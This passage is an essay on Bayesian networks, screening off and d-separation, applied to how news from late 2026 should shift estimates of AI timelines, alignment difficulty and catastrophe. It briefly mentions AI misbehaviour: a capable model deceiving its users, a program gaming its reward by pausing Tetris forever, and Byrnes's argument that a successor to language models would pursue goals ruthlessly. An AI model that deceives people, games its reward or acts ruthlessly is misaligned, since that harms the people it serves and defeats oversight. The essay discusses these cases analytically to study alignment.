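# Common causes and screening off: when one AI observation should change several risk estimates at once

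## How beliefs about AI risk can depend on one another

People who think about AI risk usually hold opinions on several questions, including when AI will match the full range of human abilities, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment). News about AI tends to shift all of these opinions together. Probability theory can help work out when it should. The main tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which claims bear on which others.

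On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Few people had expected it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that only the night before, a dinner companion had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, took the proof as a warning. In a comment included in *Claude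 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the same methods should work on anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI.

Suppose a reader learns that an AI has proved a theorem about prime numbers. She now expects human-level AI sooner, thinks alignment will be harder, and puts the chance of a catastrophe higher. If she made three separate inferences, each needs its own argument, and it is not obvious what the theorem has to do with alignment. But the proof may instead have changed her mind about one question that all three estimates depend on. In that case, a neighbour who had already made up his mind about that question could read the same news, leave all three of his estimates unchanged, and be just as reasonable.

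Deciding between these readings requires a few terms. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim if another is true, and it equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the second. Two claims are independent for a person if learning one would not change her credence in the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third claim, if this holds once she knows the third. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no loops, in which each variable has a probability conditional on the variables that point to it.

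### Common causes, chains and colliders

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the theory of common causes in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. One of his examples is a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to the example. On any night there is a 10% chance that the food is tainted. Each of the two has an 80% chance of falling ill when it is tainted and a 10% chance when it isn't, so the leading lady is ill on 17% of nights.

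The manager hears that the leading man is ill. The probability that the leading lady is ill too rises from 0.17 to 0.43, although neither has infected the other. His illness raises the probability of tainted food from 0.10 to 0.47, and tainted food would make her more likely to be ill as well. If the manager already knew whether the food was tainted, the news about him would not change her probability of illness, which would stay at 0.8 if the food was tainted and 0.1 if it was good.

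The food is a common cause: a variable with arrows to two or more others, which makes those others informative about each other. Reichenbach's name for what happens when the manager knows about the food is screening off. A variable Z screens off A from B when, once the value of Z is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

P(B | A, Z) = P(B | Z)

The equation has to hold for every value of Z, here for both tainted and good food. If the two actors also share a draughty dressing room, knowing about the food does not remove all of the correlation between their illnesses, because the room is a second common cause. And when the common cause comes in degrees, knowing it roughly is generally not enough. A manager who knows only that the food was "somewhat off" can still learn from one actor's illness how far off it was.

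Arrows can also form a chain. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) imagines a murder trial with three suspects. There is an 80% chance that the killer was the last person to hold the weapon, the last holder left fingerprints on it, and a laboratory reads the prints. The arrows run from the killer to the last holder to the laboratory reading, so the reading is evidence about the killer only because it is evidence about the holder. A detective who already knows from a reliable witness who held the weapon last learns nothing more about the killer from the laboratory.

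The middle of a chain screens off its two ends, just as a common cause screens off its effects. The two structures imply the same pattern of dependence, so no amount of data on the three variables alone is enough for a scientist to tell which one is causing the others. But someone who only wants to know how far to revise her beliefs can often revise them correctly without settling the direction of causation.

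The remaining shape, the collider, behaves in the opposite way. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and learning its value makes its causes informative about each other. Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, gives the example of a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour telephones to say that she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time. On the drive home he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and he worries less about burglars. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so a report of an earthquake before the call would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was. After the call it does, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm. Holmes never heard the alarm himself, but the telephone call was enough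 because it was an effect of the alarm.

### The rule for reading a network

Real networks combine these shapes, often with several routes between the same two variables. A general rule, called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"), shows which variables in a network are independent once certain others are known. Judea Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found the rule in the mid-1980s, according to the tutorial *D separation*.

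An analyst first traces every path between the two variables. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) defines a path as any unbroken run of arrows, whichever way they point. A variable whose value she knows blocks every path through it, except where it is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path unless she knows its value or the value of something further down the arrows from it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what she knows.

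In the theatre example, the only path between the two actors runs through the food. The food is not a collider on this path, so the path is open until the manager learns about the food. In the murder trial, the path from the killer to the laboratory is open until the detective learns who held the weapon. The path from burglary to earthquake runs through a collider, so it is closed until the telephone rings.

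If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent, but an open path doesn't guarantee that they are dependent. Two open paths can have opposite effects that cancel out, and an open path may have only a weak effect. How much an observation should change an estimate depends on the numbers on the arrows.

### A basic network for AI risk

What, then, is the single matter on which the reader's three estimates might depend? One good candidate concerns deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which is the method behind Claude and its competitors. Either this method can go all the way or it cannot. The network has five variables:

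- S, "scaling suffices": deep learning of the present kind, given more computing power, data and refinement, reaches human-level AI.
- E, the observation, in this case the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- T, human-level AI by a stated date.
- H, alignment is hard.
- C, an AI-caused catastrophe.

Arrows run from S to E, T and H, and from T and H to C. A proof like Alpöge's (E) and an early arrival (T) are both more probable if present methods have no ceiling below human level. S also affects the difficulty of alignment (H), because that depends on what sort of system has to be aligned, but the arrow doesn't show whether S makes the task harder or easier. Catastrophe (C) depends on T because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, and on H because a hard problem is easier to fail at.

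S is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly, but evidence bears on it and other claims depend on it. It is a fact about technology that is already true or false, rather than an event. This differs from Reichenbach's account, in which common causes are events that come before their effects and probabilities are frequencies in the world.

An arrow in this network records only what a person's probabilities depend on. Pearl chose the names "belief network" and "Bayesian network" partly to stress that such diagrams come from somebody's judgement. He added that the arrows may stand for inference alone, in which case their direction is mostly a convenience. Kim and Pearl labelled their burglary diagram as the belief structure of Mr Holmes. Two people can therefore draw different networks for AI risk without either making an arithmetic mistake. Drawing the arrow from S to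 E is still practical, because people find it easier to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable a cause is given its effect. For example, they can estimate how likely this proof was to come by 2026 if present methods were near their limit.

Every path in the network from E to T, H or C goes through S, and S is not a collider on any of them. The reader therefore made only one inference directly from the proof, which raised her credence in S. That changed her credences in T and H, which in turn changed her credence in C. Her neighbour was already certain of S and had nothing to update. Neither did a sceptic who was certain that S is false, although such a sceptic might do well to question that certainty. Between these extremes, the effect shrinks as credence in S nears certainty, since a credence of 0.97 can rise only slightly.

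If she has already raised C because T and H changed, raising it again because the proof was alarming would count the same evidence twice. She can also make this mistake less obviously, by reasoning in a circle. Her higher credence in S makes an early arrival more probable, and if she then treats her new estimate of the arrival date as support for S, she can become nearly certain because of a single theorem. Pearl saw this danger in any system where beliefs support one another. He avoided it by recording, for each belief, how much support came from each neighbouring belief, so that support is never passed back as new evidence to the belief it came from.

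T and H are linked even when there is no news, because each is informative about S. For a forecaster who knows S, they are independent unless she also supposes that a catastrophe, C, has happened. C is a collider, meaning that T and H both affect it, so conditioning on it links them again. She conditions on C when she asks, "If it all goes wrong, was it because AI came early or because alignment was hard?"

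The reasoning so far assumes that the evidence affects each risk estimate only through the common cause. An entry on screening off at the discussion forum LessWrong illustrates this assumption with expert opinion. If experts believe a claim only because of certain arguments, a person who has studied those arguments learns nothing more from the experts' belief. But the experts' opinion still counts if they also have some other access to the truth. Such access is an example of a bypass path, which is a route from the evidence to an estimate that does not run through the common cause. Evidence with a bypass path still matters once the common cause is known. For instance, evidence that a capable model had deceived its users would bear directly on H, so it would give the neighbour a reason to change his estimate of alignment difficulty, however sure he was of S.

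All of this can be done before anyone assigns probabilities. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, remarked that people who hesitate to estimate a conditional probability will usually say without hesitation whether one claim bears on another, given a third. The network also reduces the number of probabilities needed. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so a full table would need 31 separate probabilities, while the network above needs eleven. Using fewer is justified only if the network shows the dependencies correctly. Pearl also noted that people readily invent hidden causes, from the ego to elementary particles, because a hidden cause lets them treat the things they can see as if they were independent of each other. S is such a hidden cause. It belongs in the network if knowing it would make E irrelevant to the risk estimates, which will not be true for some observations.

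A record of past estimates is poor evidence that one belief drives them all. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries with no significant common cause, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Similarly, a forecaster's three risk estimates could all have risen gradually since 2020 for separate reasons.

### Shared evidence and entailment

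T and H can be correlated even though neither implies the other. Human-level AI could arrive in 2030 and prove easy to align, or arrive in 2090 and prove very hard to align. In the basic network, S is the only source of the correlation, so T and H are independent once S is known.

Human-level AI by 2030 logically implies human-level AI by 2040, so anyone who becomes sure of the earlier date must also be sure of the later one, whatever she thinks about deep learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of link with a dartboard on which a small circle lies inside a large one. A dart in the small circle is also in the large one, and if the throw is truly random, no earlier cause screens off one result from the other. The encyclopedia's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that theories of probabilistic causation therefore require causes and effects to be distinct,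 which rules out logical and part-whole relations.

Claims about AI risk can easily break this requirement. Someone may take "alignment is hard" to mean that developers will fail to align the first human-level systems, and "catastrophe" to mean the harm such a failure does. Then H is nearly part of C, and no discovery about scaling could screen one off from the other. One way to catch the problem is to suppose S is settled and ask whether learning one claim would still change the estimate of the other. If it would, either there is an open path between them that avoids S or their meanings overlap, and only the wording can show which. There is no sharp test for partial overlap. Two circles on the dartboard that almost coincide raise the same difficulty, and philosophers have not found a definition of distinctness that handles such cases. It helps to word H as a claim about the problem, such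 as how much work alignment takes compared with the rest of AI development, and to keep C for what happens to people.

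## A sudden fall in pretraining loss: one observation, one common cause

On November 22, 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI published previously internal figures on how well its models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022, predict text they have not seen. These figures bear on S, the claim that scaling suffices, more directly than a theorem about prime numbers does, because developers use much of their computing power and data to lower prediction error.

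### What OpenAI and METR measured

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how good the model's predictions are at the end of the first stage.

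*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". She does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

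*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, the predictor's loss is the thing to track. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a policy Pachocki proposed, in which each company would commit not to cross a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

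GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary of the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Undoing the logarithm converts each loss into the (geometric) average probability that the model gave the correct token, which is 37% at a loss of 0.99, 40% at 0.91, 47% at 0.76, and 50% at 0.69.

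METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the same figures against time. The data cover 13 models, all tested on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model.

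Pretraining loss was nearly flat before the drop in 2026. GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, according to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed that improvement.

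The shape of the curve may also be an artifact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it splits text into tokens, which can change the average even if skill doesn't change. Ord also objected that the test text is code, which newer models train on more heavily.

The evidence on this last objection is reassuring. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 downloadable models on code, web text and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. At a fixed loss, models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while the best downloadable models gained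 13.3. About half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining, at least among these models.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss depends on the resources that go into a model. A simple version is

L = L₀ + a / Kᵇ

where L is the loss and a and b are positive constants. K is effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.

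Every tenfold increase in K shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. If that part starts at 0.40 and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of it, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.08, the second by 0.064 and the third by about 0.051. So if effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, a plot of loss against time should flatten out, but OpenAI's became steeper.

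The formula also implies that the yearly fall in loss equals b times the growth rate of K times the remaining distance to the floor. Because that distance is shorter than it was in 2023, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen by more than a factor of seven to make the loss fall seven times faster. This assumes that one formula with the same constants covers the whole period, which may well be false. A different mixture of training data, for instance, could change the constants.

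A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The bend in the curve comes at about the same point, which fits the timing. gw considers this the explanation that any alternative has to improve on, but does not claim that it is certainly right.

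A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into abilities. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The figures are good evidence that pretraining had not stalled. How strongly they support the claim that deep learning leads all the way to human-level AI is a matter of judgement, and that judgement has to be an input to the network.

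### Working the update through the network

Let E now stand for the observation that the loss suddenly began to fall faster. All the probabilities from here on are invented to show how the calculation works, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose a reader gives S a credence of 0.5. She thinks a speed-up like this had a 60% chance of turning up by late 2026 if S is true, and a 20% chance if S is false. Before the news, her probability was 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 that S is true and the speed-up occurs, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 that S is false and it occurs. Once she has seen the speed-up, only these two cases remain, so her credence in S rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

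She also thinks that human-level AI by her chosen date (T) has a probability of 0.8 if S is true and 0.2 if it is false. For the claim that alignment is hard (H), she says 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who thinks that S makes alignment easier would reverse these last two numbers, and E would then lower H. The probability of catastrophe (C) depends on T and H:

- 0.30 if AI comes early and alignment is hard
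- 0.15 if alignment is hard but AI comes late
- 0.05 if AI comes early but alignment is not hard
- 0.02 if AI comes late and alignment is not hard

The gap between the last two reflects the shorter time to prepare.

To find the probability of catastrophe if S is true, she weights these four numbers by how likely each combination is. Early arrival and hard alignment occur together with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, early arrival alone with 0.32, hard alignment alone with 0.12, and neither with 0.08. The weighted average is 0.180. If S is false, the same calculation gives 0.088.

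| Claim | If S is true | If S is false | Sensitivity to S | Before E | After E | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, early human-level AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| H, alignment is hard | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| C, catastrophe | 0.180 | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.134 | 0.157 | +0.023 |

The sensitivity of a claim to S is its probability if S is true minus its probability if S is false. Each change in the table equals the change in S, which is 0.25, times the sensitivity of the claim:

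P(T | E) − P(T) = [P(S | E) − P(S)] × [P(T | S) − P(T | not S)]

For T this is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The same formula holds for H and C, with their own sensitivities. The news changes only the first bracket, since the second contains what she already believed about how T depends on S.

Evidence that affects the three estimates only through S therefore moves them in the same proportions, here about 60 to 20 to 9. Forecasters can use this to check their own reactions. If one piece of news moves a forecaster's date a lot and her chance of catastrophe very little, while another does the reverse, at least one of the two affected her estimates other than through S.

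The first bracket depends on how much more likely the evidence E is if S is true than if S is false. A reader persuaded by gw might say that a company with a two-year backlog would probably have shown a sudden fall whether or not deep learning has a ceiling further up. If she raises P(E | not S) from 0.2 to 0.4, her credence in S rises only to 0.60. T then rises by 6 points instead of 15, H by 2 instead of 5, and C by 0.9 instead of 2.3. People can therefore agree on every arrow in the network and still make updates of very different sizes because they disagree about what caused the fall.

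### What the news does for someone who already knows

For the neighbour who is certain that S is true, S screens off the news from T, so his estimate of T is 0.8 both before and after the news. The first bracket in the formula is zero, so none of his other estimates can change either.

A researcher who starts with a credence of 0.95 in S raises it to 0.983 on the same evidence. Her estimate of T rises from 0.77 to 0.79, a change of 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for the undecided reader. Her estimates of H and C move by 0.7 and 0.3 of a point. She and the undecided reader agree on how likely the speed-up was under each hypothesis and on what would follow from S, but her estimates change less because she was already nearly sure of S.

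A sceptic with a credence of 0.05 in S is as close to certainty as she is, but he should move further because he gave the speed-up a probability of 22%, while she gave it 58%. His credence in S rises to 0.136, and his estimate of T rises from 0.23 to 0.28.

The example also shows how strongly T and H are linked before any news arrives. The probability that AI comes early and alignment is hard is 0.28, compared with 0.25 if the two were independent. So if the undecided reader learned only that human-level AI will come early, her estimate of H would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. If she already knew whether S was true, learning whether AI comes early or late would not change her estimate of H, which would stay at 0.60 if S were true and 0.40 if it were false.

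The correlation shrinks as she learns about S. After she sees the loss data, learning T would raise H from 0.55 to about 0.585, a rise of 3.5 percentage points instead of 6. People who are nearly certain of S could therefore treat timelines and alignment difficulty as almost separate questions, while people who are undecided about S treat them as linked.

### When support passes along a chain

The reader's inference that the loss data support T, because they support S and S supports T, is not valid in general. One claim supports another if learning it raises the other's probability. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012), gives a counterexample with a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to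 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to zero.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose researchers showed that deep learning reaches human-level AI, but only on computers a million times more powerful than any that exist. This would make S nearly certain but an early arrival much less likely, even though S on its own makes an early arrival more likely.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003 that support carries over from the first claim to the last when the middle claim screens off one from the other. The screening off has to hold whether the middle claim is true or false. The card example doesn't meet this condition, because someone who knows that the card is red still learns a lot from hearing that it is a heart. The discovery about giant computers fails in the same way.

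Shogenji's proof leads to the sensitivity formula. It starts from the fact that the probability of T after the evidence is an average of its probabilities with S true and with S false:

P(T | E) = P(T | S, E) P(S | E) + P(T | not S, E) P(not S | E)

Under screening off, E drops out of the first factor in each product, which leaves P(T | S) and P(T | not S). The probability of T before the evidence is the same average, but with the old weights P(S) and P(not S). As Roche sets out the proof, the difference between the two averages is

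[P(T | S) − P(T)] × [P(S | E) − P(S)] / [1 − P(S)]

If E supports S and S supports T, both brackets in the numerator are positive, so the probability of T must rise. In the example, the increase is again 0.30 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.15. The first bracket divided by 1 − P(S) is the sensitivity of T to S, which here is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60.

Support also weakens along a chain. A sensitivity is the difference between two probabilities, so it cannot be greater than 1, and the probability of T can never move by more points than the probability of S. Roche and Shogenji proved a more general result in *Dwindling Confirmation* (2014): under screening off, evidence supports the far end of a chain less than it supports the middle, on any measure of support that meets a mild condition. One such measure is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The loss data multiply the undecided reader's odds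 on S by 3, on T by 1.86, on H by 1.22 and on C by 1.20.

This limits how alarming such news can reasonably be. If someone hears about the loss curve and doubles her odds of a catastrophe, she must either have more than doubled her odds on S or have found something in the news that bears on catastrophe other than through S.

Sometimes a statement is evidence by a second route, an exception for testimony that Shogenji noted and Roche discusses. The Dalai Lama is more likely to speak Hindi because he lives in India. Someone who already knows where he lives would normally learn nothing about his Hindi from hearing a person say that he lives there. But if the Dalai Lama says it himself, in Hindi, his use of the language is further evidence that he speaks it. Similarly, OpenAI's post reports that the loss fell, and the decision to publish it can be separate evidence. Pachocki writes that OpenAI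 gave competitors a clearer view of its position because shared safety measures were urgent. A reader might lower her estimate of C a little on learning that a leading company was willing to do this, whatever she thinks about S.

### The objection that AI is speeding up AI research

A more serious bypass path is that the loss may have begun to fall faster because AI models were by then doing a good part of the research at OpenAI. If so, the data are evidence that AI progress now speeds up further AI progress, which would give even someone who had always been sure of S a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

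The best evidence for such an effect comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week investigation there by METR, whose staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

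Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the finding is right, the help from AI must be much larger than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Computing power did not grow any faster, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, which is four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings the estimate to perhaps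 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra's estimate depends on the model behind it, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the pace of Anthropic's models to double in late 2025. OpenAI's models had a speedup of about the same size in 2024, when the company introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning, according to a comment on METR's report in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic's speedup may be the same one-time gain, arriving later. This is a good reason for caution about Anthropic, but it does not apply to OpenAI's loss curve because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The main rival explanation for the loss curve is still gw's account of a backlog, and if that account is right, there may be no bypass.

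Shogenji's proof can be adapted to show how much the bypass would matter. If the screening-off condition fails, E no longer drops out of the average, and the difference it makes appears as two extra terms. The resulting equation holds for any three claims:

P(T | E) − P(T) =

[P(S | E) − P(S)] × [P(T | S) − P(T | not S)]

\+ P(S | E) × [P(T | S, E) − P(T | S)]

\+ P(not S | E) × [P(T | not S, E) − P(T | not S)]

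The first line is the sensitivity formula from before, and gives the part of the update that goes through S. The other two lines give the part that does not go through S. They measure how much the evidence would still change the probability of T for someone who already knew that S was true, and for someone who already knew that it was false.

Suppose the undecided reader takes the possibility of AI-assisted research seriously. She now thinks that if S is true, the speed-up raises the probability of an early arrival from 0.80 to 0.86. If S is false, the speed-up makes no difference, because faster research would only reach the ceiling sooner. The change in S still raises T by 15 points, and the speed-up adds 0.75 × 0.06, or 4.5 points. In total, T rises by 19.5 points, from 0.50 to 0.695, and C rises by 2.8 points instead of 2.3.

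Her 0.80 was an average over the cases in which the speed-up occurred and those in which it didn't. If seeing the speed-up raises the figure to 0.86, not seeing it would have had to lower the figure to 0.71. Someone who would have kept the figure at 0.80 after seeing a flat loss curve therefore can't justify the extra 4.5 points.

The bypass accounts for less than a quarter of her update, but its share is much larger for people who are surer of S. The researcher with a credence of 0.95 in S raises T by 7.9 points, of which 5.9 bypass S. The neighbour who is certain of S raises T by 6 points, all of which bypass S. The objection therefore matters most for people who think they have nothing to learn from the news.

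The direction of the update stays the same in all these cases. Roche proved that support still carries over under a weaker condition than Shogenji's. It is enough that the evidence does not lower the probability of the last claim, both given the middle claim and given its denial. The reader's numbers meet this condition, since 0.86 is above 0.80 and 0.20 has not changed. The discovery about giant computers does not meet it, because that discovery lowers the probability of T given S.

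### How finely to define the latent variable

The bypass exists because S is too broad. It is true whether deep learning reaches human-level AI quickly, with AI doing much of the research, or slowly, through decades of human effort. The loss data help distinguish these two futures, so someone who is certain of S can still learn from the data.

The remedy is to split S in two. Let "fast S" mean that deep learning suffices and AI greatly speeds up the remaining research, and "slow S" mean that deep learning suffices but AI doesn't speed up that research much. Suppose the reader begins with a credence of 0.25 in each and 0.50 in neither. She gives T a probability of 0.95 under fast S and 0.65 under slow S, and gives E, the speed-up in the loss, probabilities of 0.84 and 0.36. Averaged over the two cases, these match her earlier figures of 0.80 for T and 0.60 for E, so the split adds detail to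 her view without changing it.

After the news, her credence is 0.525 in fast S, 0.225 in slow S and 0.25 in neither. Her probability for T is 0.525 × 0.95 + 0.225 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.695, the same as before. But the whole update now goes through the latent variable, because once she knows which of the three possibilities is true, the loss data give no further evidence about T. The 4.5 points that seemed to bypass S came from learning which version of S is more likely.

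The neighbour was certain of S, but if he was evenly divided between fast S and slow S, the news should raise his probability of fast S to 70% and his estimate of T from 0.80 to 0.86. He can say he has already taken such news into account only if he was also certain whether S was fast or slow.

Two versions may still be too few. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings on Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards an early date but only moderately towards runaway acceleration. One reason is that the feedback has several stages: better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more effective research even if computing power is short, and the research has to produce better models. Faster progress at Anthropic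 is strong evidence for the first stage but very weak evidence about whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress later. A forecaster who cares about runaway acceleration needs a latent variable that distinguishes these possibilities, while one who cares only about the date may not.

S can be divided into too many values. A complete description of the future of AI would screen off every piece of evidence from every estimate, but nobody could attach probabilities to it, and it would not explain why three particular estimates moved. Each new value also needs its own numbers for E, T and H. It makes sense to stop dividing S once knowing its value would make the evidence at hand irrelevant, or nearly irrelevant, to the estimates being made. The original yes-or-no version is fine enough for the loss data if a forecaster thinks OpenAI was merely working through a backlog, but she needs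 at least the split between fast and slow if she thinks AI models did much of the work.

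## Whether present methods reach human-level AI: one cause, opposite effects on alignment

The undecided reader thought alignment would be harder if deep learning reaches human-level AI, so the loss data raised her estimate of H. Other well-informed people would conclude from the same network and the same rise in P(S), from 0.50 to 0.75, that alignment will probably be easier than they had feared. Both sides agree that S has become more probable, so whether H becomes more or less probable depends only on the sign of its sensitivity to S, P(H | S) − P(H | not S). That sign depends on which of two kinds of AI, neither yet built, would be harder to align: a much more capable descendant of today's language models, or whatever replaces them if that line of development ends short of human level.

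### Why a replacement might be harder to align

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, because they lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain uses. Byrnes thinks someone will eventually find that method, probably in 5 to 25 years. Once it does anything impressive, he expects that 0 to 30 person-years of further work, done within two years, will turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects training it to take so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could do it.

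The companion essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), explains why such a system would be harder to align. A pretrained language model outputs its own predictions of what people would write, so human behaviour directly becomes the model's behaviour. In Byrnes's made-up example, an untrained network would produce a difficult mathematical proof with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 1 in 1,000, training on human ratings to 1 in 100, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total increase on a logarithmic scale. The model acquires human habits and motives along with human-like output, and most people who write kindly are not planning to betray anyone.

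Brains learn from other people differently than language models do. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but doesn't start wanting to queue. A brain-like AI would treat everything people do as information in the same way. Its wants would come from a reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing, and programmers have a poor record of writing these. One program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game for ever. Evolution gave people social instincts that make kindness rewarding in itself, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent in code. Byrnes therefore expects the successor to language models to be ruthless unless someone works out how to do this, even if language models like Claude behave well.

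So far, the argument makes S good news about H. In the essay *How hard a problem is alignment*, the author also reports growing less pessimistic over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and the progress in aligning them. The author now suspects that alignment is harder than the steam engine was but probably easier than the Apollo programme, yet guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work is done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time.

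Byrnes, however, does not find S comforting. *Foom & Doom 2* rejects the idea that developers should simply stay with language models. Byrnes doubts that they can reach human level, and expects that if they did, they would invent the more dangerous method themselves. Byrnes's main reason is that they could probably reach it only by losing what makes them safe today. Reinforcement learning would determine more of their behaviour and imitation less, and they would keep learning after release. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that either language models remain imitators and some other method reaches superintelligence, or someone changes them until they search for whatever achieves a goal. Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

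So Byrnes's own values for P(H | S) and P(H | not S) are both high and fairly close. S is clearly good news for someone who accepts his explanation of why today's models behave well but expects it to hold up to human level.

The basic network also doesn't account for the worry that language models would invent their own successor. If human-level language models are easy to align but soon build successors that aren't, a forecaster could have a low H and still have a high C. She should either word H to cover the successors or draw an arrow directly from S to C.

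### Why success might bring no comfort

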